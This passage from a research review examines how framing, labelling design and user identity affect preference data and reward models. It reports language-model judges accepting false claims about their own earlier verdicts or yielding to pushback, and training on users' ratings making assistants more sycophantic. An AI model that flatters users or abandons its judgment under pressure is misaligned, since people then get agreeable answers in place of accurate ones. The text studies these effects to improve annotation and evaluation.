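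Participants explicitly objected on only 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% went undetected by this measure. One participant had picked a reply explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The next page instead showed the rejected reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. The participant defended it as "specific and accurate".

That participant clearly adopted the swapped reply, but most did not. Only 42 of the 200 justifications drew on the content of the swapped reply. Another 69 described the reply the person had originally chosen, and 71, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to trace to either. Some people may have remembered their choice and assumed the page had an error, or may have noticed the swap and said nothing. Language models did the initial coding of the justifications, and Wu says a check by human coders would strengthen the results.

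The study shows that asking annotators to explain a choice is a poor way to catch a recording error. It does not show that 91% of preference labels are wrong or would change on a second try, because participants chose before the swap and were not asked to choose again. To test stability directly, researchers would have to show people the same pair twice, some time apart. Wu leaves this to future work.

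The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This hints more directly that the labels are unreliable. Many of these pairs may have been so close that people had no firm preference. But agreement would also be low if people had stable but different preferences.

Wu then ran a similar test on fifteen language-model judges, with 200 pairs per condition. Each judge picked a reply and gave reasons. In the next message, Wu calmly told the judge that it had preferred the other reply and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. To catch the error, a judge only needed to refer back to its original verdict, which was still in the conversation.

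When the first answer gave a choice without reasons, acceptance of the false statement rose significantly in four of the fifteen models. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected the statement almost every time. Wu concludes that some models had been comparing the statement with their earlier reasoning, while others could check it against the replies.

Judges gave in far more often when the message reported their choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and that they should reconsider. The median rate across thirteen models was 91%, excluding two models for which a coding error had mixed the two kinds of message. This is much closer to a framing effect than the swaps are, because the message pushes the judge towards a particular reply without giving a reason.

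### What random label errors do to a reward model

To find out how wrong labels affect training, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected replies in a random share of about 161,000 pairs from the same dataset. Wu trained two kinds of reward model, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested all the models on 8,552 pairs with unswapped labels.

Accuracy on the test pairs fell very little until half the labels were swapped. The reward margin, the average score gap in favor of the preferred reply, fell much faster. For the smaller model, it halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped, and for the larger one, when about 33% were.

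The Bradley-Terry model explains why the two measures come apart. Suppose annotators would pick reply *A* over reply *B* with probability *p*, and someone swaps a random fraction *s* of the labels. The share of labels that favor *A* becomes

$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2s)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If *s* is below one half, *p′* stays on the same side of 50% as *p*, so the same reply wins. But *p′* moves closer to 50%, so the score gap that fits the labels, log(*p′*/(1 − *p′*)), shrinks. The table shows this effect for a pair whose true gap is 1.0, alongside Wu's accuracy figures.

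| Labels swapped | Expected gap for a true gap of 1.0 | Measured fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 |

Accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher, so it changes little as the gap between the scores shrinks. At 50%, the labels contain no information about which reply people preferred, and accuracy drops to chance.

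Wu also tested best-of-N selection. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 candidate replies, and each reward model selected the reply it scored highest from sets of increasing size. The reward model trained on unswapped labels then scored the selected replies. When the selecting model was also trained on unswapped labels, selection raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank as more labels were swapped, and at 50% selection did no better than picking at random.

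A developer who looked only at the corrupted models' own scores would miss this and think that selection was working. Even the model trained on 50% swapped labels gave its winners higher scores as the number of candidates grew. Purely random scores would show the same pattern, since the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of two.

The experiment covers the steps from labels to reward model to reply selection, but Wu did not train a policy by reinforcement learning. The final scores also came from another reward model, so they don't show how people would have rated the selected replies.

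Random swaps are also a poor stand-in for framing because they shrink the gap between two replies towards zero, whereas a frame can push it in a particular direction. Suppose a correct reply leads by 1.0, and annotators who have just read the user's opinion give the reply that agrees with it an extra 1.4. If the user is wrong, the correct reply now trails by 0.4. More data would help the model recover the right winner despite 30% random swaps, but under this frame it would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong one. Optimising a policy against the model's scores could then amplify the error.

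Accuracy might also fail to reveal this problem when the training and test labels share the same bias. Wu tested every model on unswapped labels, but developers usually take both sets from the same annotation process. If the same frame influenced both, the reward model could predict the test labels very well because it had learned the frame's effect.

Wu tested which labels matter most by swapping 30% of them in each case. Swapping the pairs with the smallest reward margins nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those with the largest margins left it mostly intact. A frame is most likely to change an annotator's choice when the replies are close, so the errors it causes may do more damage than the same number of errors spread evenly, even before considering their direction.

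### Labels that say who wrote the text

A source label such as "written by AI" may make people think less of a text. Researchers test this by showing different people the same text with different labels.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, tested the effect of source labels on ratings of 100 pieces of relationship advice, half written by people and half by GPT-4. In their first experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no significant effect on ratings of overall quality. But almost a third of the people they recruited were excluded because they failed to recall their instructions. In the second experiment, with 500 participants, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added an icon. Advice labelled as human averaged 3.91 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.60 for advice labelled as AI, a difference of about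 0.26 standard deviations.

The AI-labelled advice had also scored lower in the first experiment, but the difference did not meet the researchers' strict significance threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.038). So the two results are compatible, and the second may be clearer because more people noticed the label.

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable effect of source labels on ratings of two very short stories, both written by Claude. The 254 participants rated the stories an average of 4.72 out of 7 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label. The label did change how much work people thought had gone into the stories, with typical estimates of 148 minutes for a human author and 6 minutes for an AI.

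This null result doesn't contradict the result for advice. The gap between the human and AI labels is about 0.14 standard deviations, and with roughly 80 people per group, the true effect could easily be 0.26 or zero. The effect also varied with readers' attitudes to AI. Those with negative attitudes were less willing to recommend a story with an AI label than one with a human label, while those with positive attitudes showed no such preference. A label's effect on preference data may therefore depend on which raters the developer hires.

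In both experiments, people rated one text at a time. In a preference pair, the annotator compares two replies, so the effect of labeling both may cancel out. If "written by AI" lowers both ratings by the same number of points, the annotator still prefers the same reply.

The effect of a label on only one reply can't cancel in this way. In the second advice experiment, GPT-4's advice scored 0.59 points higher than the human advice on average, whichever label it carried. An AI label lowered the score by 0.31 points compared with a human one. Labelling both texts truthfully would have roughly halved GPT-4's lead. A developer who mixes human-written and model-written replies should hide the source of both.

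Even a shared label's effect cancels out only if it is the same for good and bad replies. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found a clear case where it was not. They had 505 people rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each participant saw either the same source label on every comment or no label at all.

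People rated the sound comments about 3.8 under every label. The fallacious comments averaged 2.53 when labelled as AI-written and 3.35 when labelled as human-written, so the gap between sound and fallacious comments shrank from about 1.3 points to about 0.5. Labelling both comments as human-written would therefore cause what reward-model research calls a ranking change, because the label raises only the fallacious comment's rating and its effect does not cancel out.

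The three language-model judges in the same study gave much the same ratings whatever the label. Nahar and colleagues did not test direct comparisons, where the effect on people might be smaller because a sound argument next to a fallacious one could make the flaw easier to spot.

Ordinary chat annotation probably avoids most of this problem because annotators usually know that a model wrote both replies. Fallacious comments labeled as AI-written scored close to unlabeled ones (2.53 and 2.40), so telling annotators that an AI wrote both replies seems unlikely to make them much more forgiving of bad reasoning. They might well be more forgiving if told that a person wrote both.

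## Who labels a conversation and how much of it they see

Question wording and source labels can affect ratings even when the annotator reads a single short text. When a conversation has several turns, the developer must also decide how much of it annotators should read and whether the person who took part in it should be the one to choose between the replies.

### How much of the conversation to show

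Reading a long conversation takes time and tires annotators, so developers are tempted to show only the last part. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) tested how this affects ratings. Crowdworkers rated replies from 40 conversations, typically 10 or 11 messages long, in which one person recommended films to another. They saw none, some or all of the earlier messages, and the replies were the same each time. In separate tasks, they judged whether a reply was relevant to the user's request (yes or no) and how useful it was to the user (on a three-point scale).

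Annotators who saw no history gave more positive ratings on both questions. If a user asks for "another one like that" and the reply suggests *Alien*, someone who can't see the earlier messages has no reason to object. As in the space station example, the difference comes mostly from missing information rather than framing.

The annotators rated replies one at a time. If they were choosing between two replies instead, hiding the conversation history would mainly help the reply that ignores it. For example, if the user said at the start that they hate horror films, annotators who read this will choose a comedy over *Alien*, while those who didn't might choose either.

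The amount of history also affected how much annotators agreed. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Earlier messages shown | Agreement on relevance | Agreement on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Some | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Agreement on relevance rose steadily as annotators read more of the conversation. Users tended to state their preferences early, so annotators who had read more had less to guess.

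For usefulness, annotators also saw the user's next message, which often showed whether the suggestion was useful. If the user replied "Great, I'll watch it tonight", annotators could agree that it was useful without reading anything else. The full history sometimes contradicted that message, for example if the user had said earlier that they had already seen the film. Some annotators then went by the user's reaction and others by the history. The three-point scale gave them more ways to disagree, but it was the same in all three conditions, so it can't explain the drop in agreement from 0.68 to 0.56. With only 40 replies, some of that drop could be chance.

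Usefulness labels given with no conversation history matched those given with the full history only 15% of the time, compared with 61% for relevance labels.

Annotators usually label preference pairs before the user has written anything further, so their work is closer to the relevance task, which supports showing them the full history. Showing it also matters if the reward model will read the whole conversation. Annotators who see only the last message can't penalize a reply for contradicting an earlier one, so their labels don't train the reward model to do so.

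Annotators have less to read if they see only the latest exchange and the message in which the user first said what they wanted. Siro and colleagues found that this raised agreement to 0.75 for relevance and 0.71 for usefulness, higher than with the full history. Agreement was lower with summaries written by GPT-4, at 0.60 and 0.63, and annotators complained that the summaries left out the user's emotions.

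The shortcut suits film recommendations because users in this dataset rarely changed their minds. If a user corrected their request halfway through, the first message would mislead every annotator in the same way, and they could agree on the wrong labels. The researchers had no ratings from the original users, so they could measure whether annotators agreed but not whether they were right about what the user wanted.

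### Participants and outside readers

In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022) had both users and outsiders rate the same conversations. The 51 users brought real questions to a chat service in which people played the AI system. After each conversation, the user rated every turn and the whole conversation from 0 to 4. Three outsiders then read the transcript, imagined themselves in the user's place and rated it in the same way.

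The median of the three outside ratings matched the user's rating on 39% of turns and 33% of whole conversations. Much of the disagreement was about whether a good reply deserved a 3 or a 4. Treating those two grades as one raised agreement to 68% and 62%.

The researchers then asked the outsiders to reconsider their ratings, first alone and then after seeing one another's. For whole conversations, agreement among the outsiders rose from slightly below chance to 0.40 on a scale like Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.96 after a group discussion. But the outsiders' ratings came no closer to the users' preferences. When a user had rated one conversation above another, the outsiders' combined ratings put the two in the same order 71% of the time, both before they reconsidered and after the discussion.

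The users and outsiders differed by at least two points on 33 of the conversations examined, and the user gave the lower rating in 29 of these. The most common complaint was that replies were too short to be useful. Two users were annoyed by slow replies, and slowness is hard to notice in a finished transcript.

Outsiders also struggle to judge how a conversation felt to the user. Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, compared how much users liked their conversations with chat models with how much three outsiders liked them on average. The two ratings correlated only weakly, at 0.14 for conversations about emotional experiences and 0.35 for those about factual topics, and only the second correlation was statistically significant. The outsiders barely agreed with one another either, so some of their disagreement with users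 is probably noise.

One of their examples concerns style rather than overall preference. A user began rather formally, the model answered with "Ah" and "huh", and the user gradually became more casual. The user rated the similarity of their styles 2 out of 5, while the outsiders rated it 4.33 on average. The researchers suggest that the user remembered having to adapt, while the outsiders noticed that the styles had converged. Outsiders also find it hard to tell what a writer felt from a single piece of writing. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), agreement between outsiders' and writers' labels for the emotions in the writers' posts had a kappa between 0 and 0.45.

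People who label preference data usually choose the better of two replies, which is simpler than rating satisfaction. Participants and outsiders agree much more on this choice than on satisfaction ratings. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website where people put questions to two models and vote for the better answer. The researchers asked experts to judge some of the same pairs without seeing the votes. *VisionArena* (2024) did this for questions about images, and *BigCodeArena* (2025) for programming conversations with several turns.

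| Study | Participant and expert agree | Two experts agree |
|---|---|---|
| *Chatbot Arena* | 72–83% | 79–90% |
| *VisionArena*, ties excluded | 72% | 77% |
| *BigCodeArena* | 80% and 86% | 83% |

In the programming study, the two experts agreed with the original voters about as often as with each other. In *Chatbot Arena*, experts agreed with one another somewhat more often than with the voters, mostly because voters had made mistakes or missed factual errors. So the participant's label is not always the better one, because someone who knows what they wanted may still not know whether the answer is true.

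People don't fully agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of personalized replies again after three days and preferred the same one 68% of the time. The replies may have been unusually hard to tell apart, so self-agreement could be higher on other data. But when a participant and an outsider agree 72% of the time, their choices may differ no more than the participant's own choices would from one week to the next.

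One annotator in *AttuneBench* (2026) predicted which replies participants had preferred in seven conversations, one of which was the annotator's own. They correctly predicted their own earlier choices in 60% of the comparisons in that conversation, and other participants' choices in an average of 64% in the other six. This is only one person and one conversation, but it shows why a study comparing participants with outsiders should also ask the participants to choose twice.

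Disagreement is also more common when the difference in quality is small. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) compared users' ratings of whole dialogues with experts' choices between pairs of those dialogues. The experts disagreed with the users' ranking 45% of the time when the two ratings differed by one point, and 16% of the time when they differed by four.

It remains unclear whether outsiders' ratings get closer to users' ratings as a conversation proceeds. They might, because each message gives outsiders more information about what the user wants. But the gap could also grow as the user becomes frustrated or adapts to the assistant in ways that a transcript doesn't show. Chu and colleagues don't report agreement separately for early and late turns. Both groups in their study also rated the turns after the conversation had ended, so they rated even the first reply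 with hindsight.

Memory could also widen the gap. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2021) studied spoken conversations with a chatbot. Outsiders' averaged ratings of single turns correlated with outsiders' ratings of the whole conversation, but not with the speakers' own ratings. The researchers point out that outsiders could reread the transcript, while speakers could forget what had happened. To settle the question, a study would need to collect both groups' choices at each turn, before either group could see what came next.

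### When the person who asked also chooses

In author-coupled labelling, the person who wrote the prompt also chooses between the replies. This suits the collection of live conversations. The user has to read the replies anyway before writing the next message, so choosing takes only a few more seconds. They also know what they meant by a vague question, and nobody else has to read the history.

Independent labelling costs more. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) takes its prompts from existing collections of conversations and uses three to five annotators to judge each pair of final replies, and each annotator must read the conversation first. But the developer gets several opinions on each pair, can choose annotators who know the subject, and can discard labels far from the rest.

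Independent labelling might also reduce sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* suggests two reasons why annotators might choose a reply that agrees with a user's false belief. They may find it kinder or more supportive, even if they don't share the belief. Or they may share the belief and think the reply is correct, which the paper calls self-agreement. If self-agreement matters much, the problem should be worst when users label their own conversations. The paper therefore conjectures that this author-coupled labelling produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than independent labelling.

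A simple calculation shows when this would matter. Suppose a share *m* of people hold a false belief. Those who hold it choose the agreeing reply with probability *a*, and everyone else chooses it with probability *b*. A user who sincerely states the belief must hold it, so author-coupled labelling favors the agreeing reply with probability *a*. An independent annotator drawn at random from the same population favors it with probability

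$$m\,a + (1-m)\,b$$

The difference between the two is (1 − *m*)(*a* − *b*). If *a* is 70%, *b* is 20% and one person in five holds the belief, users choose the agreeing reply 70% of the time and independent annotators choose it 30% of the time. A reward model fitted to the users' labels would score the agreeing reply about 0.85 above the correct one, and a model fitted to the independent labels would score it about 0.85 below.

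If four in five people hold the belief, independent annotators choose the reply that agrees with it 60% of the time, and switching to them achieves little. Independent labelling works best against mistakes that few people make. It also doesn't stop annotators from choosing agreement out of kindness.

The two methods can also produce different biases on contested questions. If people on both sides of a political dispute label their own conversations, each side may reward replies that agree with it, and the reward model can learn sycophancy, scoring replies higher when they agree with the user. Independent annotators who prefer their own opinions would instead bias the scores towards whichever view is more common among them, whatever the user believes.

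Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture directly. The closest evidence comes from Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), who used a language model in *From Preference Data to Personalization* to grade how far replies in three preference datasets agreed with the user. They took the share of pairs in which the preferred reply agreed more and subtracted the share in which it agreed less, so positive numbers mean that people tended to prefer agreement.

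| Dataset | All claims by users | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

*Figures are in percentage points.*

Much of the preference for agreement in these datasets is harmless, because people should prefer a reply that agrees with a valid claim. The 23.4-point figure for Chatbot Arena is the worrying one, because voters there often favored the more agreeable reply when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid.

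This pattern fits the conjecture but doesn't test it. In all three datasets, the people choosing were real users or played the part of one, so there are no independent labellers to compare them with. Annotators in Community Alignment showed hardly any preference for agreement, which suggests that author-coupled labelling doesn't always produce a strong one. However, they also had less opportunity to show one, because the two replies were equally agreeable in 70% of pairs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that the datasets also differ in who the annotators were, what they discussed and what instructions they were given.

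Evidence from a trained model has the same limitation. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, trained a language model on PRISM, in which participants rated replies to their own prompts. The training made the model more sycophantic, more inclined to build a relationship with the user, and wordier. When 530 of the original participants returned two years later, they preferred the trained versions to the original model in blind conversations. So training on people's ratings of replies to their own prompts can make an assistant more sycophantic and still produce one that people like. But we can't tell whether these effects arose because the raters had written the prompts, since the researchers didn't train another model on ratings of the same replies by people who hadn't.

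A fairly simple direct test would ask users to choose between replies to their own prompts, then ask independent annotators to choose between the same replies after reading the same history. Both groups would also say what they believed about the user's claim. If self-agreement is the cause, independent annotators who share the user's mistake should choose much as the user did, and the others should choose the correction more often. Training one reward model on each set of labels would show whether the difference carries over to the models' scores.

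*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper behind the Community Alignment dataset, reports more than 2,500 prompts with labels from at least ten people each. Overlapping labels like these would supply part of the data the test needs, because they show how much annotators differ on the same prompt. The test would also need a record of which label came from the prompt's author.

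### How one choice affects the next comparison

The reply a user chooses usually becomes part of the live conversation, so the first choice affects every later record as well as the first label.

Suppose a user says their tomato plant has yellow leaves and asks whether it needs more water. Reply *A* agrees and recommends watering it daily. Reply *B* suggests checking the soil first, because too much water can also turn leaves yellow. The user chooses *A*.

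At the second turn, the user asks how much water to give each day and chooses a reply that suggests a full liter over one that suggests half a liter. At the third turn, the user reports that the leaves are now falling off and asks about fertilizer. Any reply that blames overwatering has to contradict two earlier replies from the assistant.

If the user had chosen *B*, they might have written next that the soil was soggy, and the third turn might have been about repotting. The developer would then have collected comparisons about drainage instead of how much water to give each day. With two replies per turn, four sequences of choices are possible before the third comparison, and the developer sees only one of them for each user.

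A framing effect at the first turn can therefore affect the records from later turns. Suppose a change in the question's wording raises the share of users who choose *A* from 50% to 70%. If everyone continues for three turns, 70% of the records from the second and third turns will have *A* in their history, even if the wording doesn't influence any later choice.

The later labels may still be correct, since both replies at the third turn share the same history and can be compared fairly. But the reward model will be trained on more conversations in which the assistant has already agreed with the user and fewer in which it has corrected them, so its scores may be less reliable in the latter.

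The first choice has even more influence in PRISM. Participants rated opening replies from up to four models, and the highest-rated model then wrote both replies at every later turn. Ties for the highest score were broken at random, according to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Each model's later turns therefore come only from participants who gave it the highest score, or a tied highest score, at the start.

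This design also limits what a reward model can learn from later turns. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on many different subsets of PRISM and compared their predictions for pairs they had and hadn't seen in training. The reward models had learned to favor the style of particular language models and had memorized many of the exceptions. When the same language model had written both replies, as at every later turn, the reward models couldn't rely on this preference and did worse, especially on pairs they had trained on. The study shows associations rather than causes, and it didn't test how earlier choices affect later scores. But it suggests that a reward model's accuracy on opening turns may be a poor guide to how well it judges the rest of a conversation.

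Developers can avoid this dependence by not letting annotators' choices shape the conversation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* takes users' messages from existing conversations, generates new assistant replies for the middle turns, and collects preferences only on the final reply. But the users wrote their messages in response to the original replies, so those messages may not fit the new ones. For example, "the second option worked" might follow a new reply that offers only one option.

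Another possibility is to let users choose as usual but, in randomly selected conversations, continue with the reply they rejected. The developer could then compare later choices after *A* and after *B* without users' own preferences deciding which history they got. Some users would probably spend the next turn complaining about the reply they disliked, or give up. Doing this in a small share of conversations would limit the annoyance while still showing how much the first choice matters.

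## Testing reward models for effects of wording and of who the user is

A reward model can score the same reply under thousands of frames, while an annotator can rate it under only a few because people get tired and remember their earlier answers. Researchers have tried frames ranging from one word in the user's question to a full personality profile of the user. Their experiments measure only the reward model's scores, so they don't show how an assistant trained on those scores would behave.

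### "Best" and "worst" in the question

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten reward models to score single-token answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. They then repeated the test with "best" and with "worst" in place of "greatest".

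"Best" and "greatest" mean nearly the same thing here, so swapping them is a true test of framing. All ten models did well, each with a high correlation between its two sets of scores.

Changing "best" to "worst" should change the scores, because a good answer to one question is usually a bad answer to the other. Less obviously, the change also affected how sensitive the models were to differences in tone between words. The researchers measured how steeply scores rose or fell with emotional tone, using a list that rates words from −5 to 5. For "best", nine of the ten models were more sensitive to differences among positive words than among negative ones. For "worst", the models were on average more sensitive to differences among negative words, but only five of the ten showed this pattern.

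Christian and colleagues compare this with a finding about people choosing between two vacations, one exciting but expensive and far away, the other unremarkable in every way. People tend to pick the exciting trip both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel, because the two questions lead them to focus on different features.

They suggest that reward models may similarly be poor at telling a bad reply from a terrible one, because developers ask annotators which reply is better, not which is worse. The experiment doesn't test this, because "best" and "worst" appeared in the user's question, and the question put to annotators isn't part of a reward model's input. If annotators were fully consistent, both questions would give the same ranking. Testing whether the wording matters would require collecting labels with each question and fitting a reward model to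 each set.

The models also tended to give common words higher scores. After the researchers controlled for emotional tone, this tendency was statistically significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". So even "best" and "greatest" are not completely interchangeable. One-word answers are very different from ordinary replies, and the researchers didn't formally test whether the framing results hold for longer text.

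Some of the lowest scores went to words for groups of people. In one model, a search for the lowest-scoring two-token answers found "Jews" both when the question asked for the "greatest" and when it asked for the "worst". As an answer to the "worst" question, it is antisemitic and deserves a very low score, but that doesn't explain its low score on the "greatest" question. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mostly in rejected replies in the training data, so the models learn to penalize them in any context.

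### "I am a woman" before a reply

If a word for a group can change a reply's score, so might a sentence that says the speaker belongs to one. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* uses two measures to test this. For the first, the researchers put one sentence (*p*₁) before a reply and another (*p*₂) before an identical copy. The win rate *w* is how often the model prefers the copy with *p*₁. With no bias it would be 50%, so the win-rate deviation is

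$$\omega = w(p_1, p_2) - 0.5$$

The second measure uses ordinary preference pairs, in which one reply is better than the other. The researchers put *p*₁ before the better reply and *p*₂ before the worse one, and compare the model's accuracy with its accuracy when neither reply has an added sentence:

$$\alpha = \text{acc}(p_1, p_2) - \text{acc}(\text{none}, \text{none})$$

One reward model, built on Llama 2 7B, was trained on posts from a Reddit forum for legal advice, where upvotes determined which of two comments counted as better. It scored the version with "I am a woman." above the version with "I am a man." in about 90% of cases (a win-rate deviation of 0.40), and above the version with no added sentence in almost 99%.

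The 90% figure shows that the preference is consistent, but not that it is strong. The two copies were otherwise identical, so even a tiny advantage would decide the comparison. The accuracy deviation is more informative about strength because it measures the added sentence's effect when the responses also differ in quality. The model's accuracy without any added sentences was 79%.

| Before the better reply | Before the worse reply | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
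|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | +5.8 |
| "I am a man." | "I am a woman." | −9.2 |
| Nothing | "I am a woman." | −18.0 |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a woman." | −0.1 |

In the third case, the model chose the better reply only 61% of the time. In the last case, the sentence had almost no effect because both replies included it. Another model, trained on a forum about human resources, chose the better reply 47% of the time, worse than guessing, when "I am a man." came before the better reply and "I am a woman." came before the worse one.

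These preferences seem to come mostly from the preference data. Before training, the base models (the language models that reward models start from) differed in their preferences. After training on the Reddit data, they all tended to favor "I am a woman." over "I am a man." and "I am black." over the other statements about race. Models trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where language models wrote the replies, instead preferred replies with no added sentence. That is reasonable, because "I am a woman" is false when a chatbot says it.

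It is less clear why the Reddit data had this effect. Reddit users may like comments that draw on personal experience, since even adding "I am a man." raised the legal-advice model's score 93% of the time. But this wouldn't explain why "I am a woman." did even better.

The added sentence is part of the reply, so it describes whoever is answering, not the user. The results therefore don't show what happens when a user says "I am a woman". In the race and gender test described earlier, which changed the prompt instead, the male versions scored higher.

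The models also read both replies in a single text, which makes the contrast between the two sentences easy to notice. A model that scores each reply separately might react less. All the base models date from 2023 or earlier, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current reward models.

### Training with randomly added sentences

The same researchers tried to remove the effect by changing the training data. They made three versions of each preference pair, put randomly chosen sentences before the replies, and kept the original label. Relying on the added sentences could then no longer help the model predict which reply people had preferred.

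This worked well for the sentences used in training. The retrained model showed almost no preference between "I am a woman." and "I am a man.", and the sentences had much less effect on its accuracy. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed about the same. Training with sentences about race also reduced the effect of sentences about gender, but by less than training with sentences about gender did.

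However, the retrained models scored replies clearly higher when they had no added sentence. The researchers think the models had learned to recognize unnecessary text. But they had added the sentences at random, so the labels did not train the models to penalize them. The training seems to have left this preference in place while removing a different one.

Keeping the original label also assumes that the added sentence is irrelevant. That is usually safe for a sentence about whoever wrote the reply, but not for one about the user. For example, adding "I am a woman" at random to questions about zolpidem doses and keeping every label would train the model to ignore the user's sex, which affects the recommended dose.

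### Dialect in replies and questions

The way users write can also reveal something about them. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They compared it with what they call White Mainstream English, the variety that schools and employers usually treat as standard.

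They took 1,843 non-programming items from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Each had a prompt, a better reply and a worse one. They translated all three into African American Language, using grammar and spelling rules that its speakers had helped check. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 models were less accurate on the translated items, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In the PIN example, one model preferred a refusal when the text was in mainstream English but a reply that gave the PIN when the text was in African American Language. These are changes in ranking, because the model compares two replies to the same prompt.

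The researchers then paired each prompt with the same reply written in both dialects. When the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models scored the reply in White Mainstream English higher. The researchers conclude that reward models steer conversations towards White Mainstream English.

The prompt's dialect made little difference to this preference. The mainstream reply's average advantage was 0.57 standard deviations after a prompt in African American Language and 0.62 after a mainstream prompt. So the models seem to react far more to how the reply is written than to who is asking.

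It is debatable whether an assistant should answer in the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The reward models' preference for replies in standard English may therefore match what some users want. The models' loss of accuracy is much harder to defend, because these users need the better reply as much as anyone else.

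The translation method could explain part of both results. In an earlier check, students who spoke African American Language rated the spelling rules 4.7 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.0 for naturalness. One translated reply contains "uploat" for "upload", which a reward model might penalize as a typo. Mire and colleagues didn't include a control with ordinary misspellings.

The models also scored 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly social media posts and their mainstream equivalents. This time, nine models scored the African American Language version higher, six scored the mainstream version higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts had no prompt and were unlike chat replies, so the results can't settle the matter either. But they show that the penalty doesn't appear for every kind of text.

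In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer fixed. She tested ten newer reward models on 1,200 reasoning problems, each paired with its correct answer. Positive numbers in the table mean the answer scored higher after the standard English version of the question.

| Type of problem | Average difference in score |
|---|---|
| Programming | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
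| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

The direction of the effect depended on the task, and no effect was larger than a quarter of a standard deviation. Across all the problems, five models scored answers significantly higher after questions in standard English, three after questions in African American Language, and two showed no significant difference. The averages in the table combine raw scores from models with very different scales, so models whose scores vary widely influence them more.

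### Why the dialect results differ

A single model could produce both studies' seemingly conflicting results, because the studies measured different things. Mire and colleagues compared scores for different replies to the same prompt, while Elle compared scores for the same reply to different prompts. As explained earlier, people's choices don't determine how a reward model's scores should compare across prompts. The differences Elle found could therefore come from some prompts raising or lowering the scores of all their replies equally, which wouldn't change which reply wins.

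The studies also used different data. Mire and colleagues removed programming questions, and programming was the only task on which Elle found a clear advantage for standard English. Mire and colleagues' results also changed direction between the translated and human-written texts, although the models were the same, so the choice of text can evidently matter a great deal.

The choice of model can also affect the results. No reward model appears in both studies, and Elle found opposite effects in two models from the same developer. The average difference was +0.41 for the model built on Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training and −0.19 for the one built on the version with it.

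The studies' different measures are enough to make their results compatible, but the studies can't show how much the data and models also contributed. To find out, researchers would need to run the same models on questions in both dialects, each with a right and a wrong answer in standard English, and check whether the gap between the two answers' scores changes with the dialect. A version of each question with ordinary misspellings would show whether the models are reacting to the dialect or just to unusual spelling.

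Elle did include this kind of control in a separate test of question-answering language models. African American Language lowered their accuracy by about 3.1 percentage points, compared with at most 1.2 for random changes to letters or translation into other languages. This suggests that the dialect's effect on those models isn't just due to spelling noise, but it doesn't show the same for reward models.

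Elle also scored isolated words as answers to the "greatest thing ever" question. Words found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than words found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Elle concludes that any penalty for dialect depends on context rather than on individual words. But none of these words is a sensible answer to the question, so the scores are weak evidence of how a reward model would treat them in a real conversation.

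### Psychological profiles of the user

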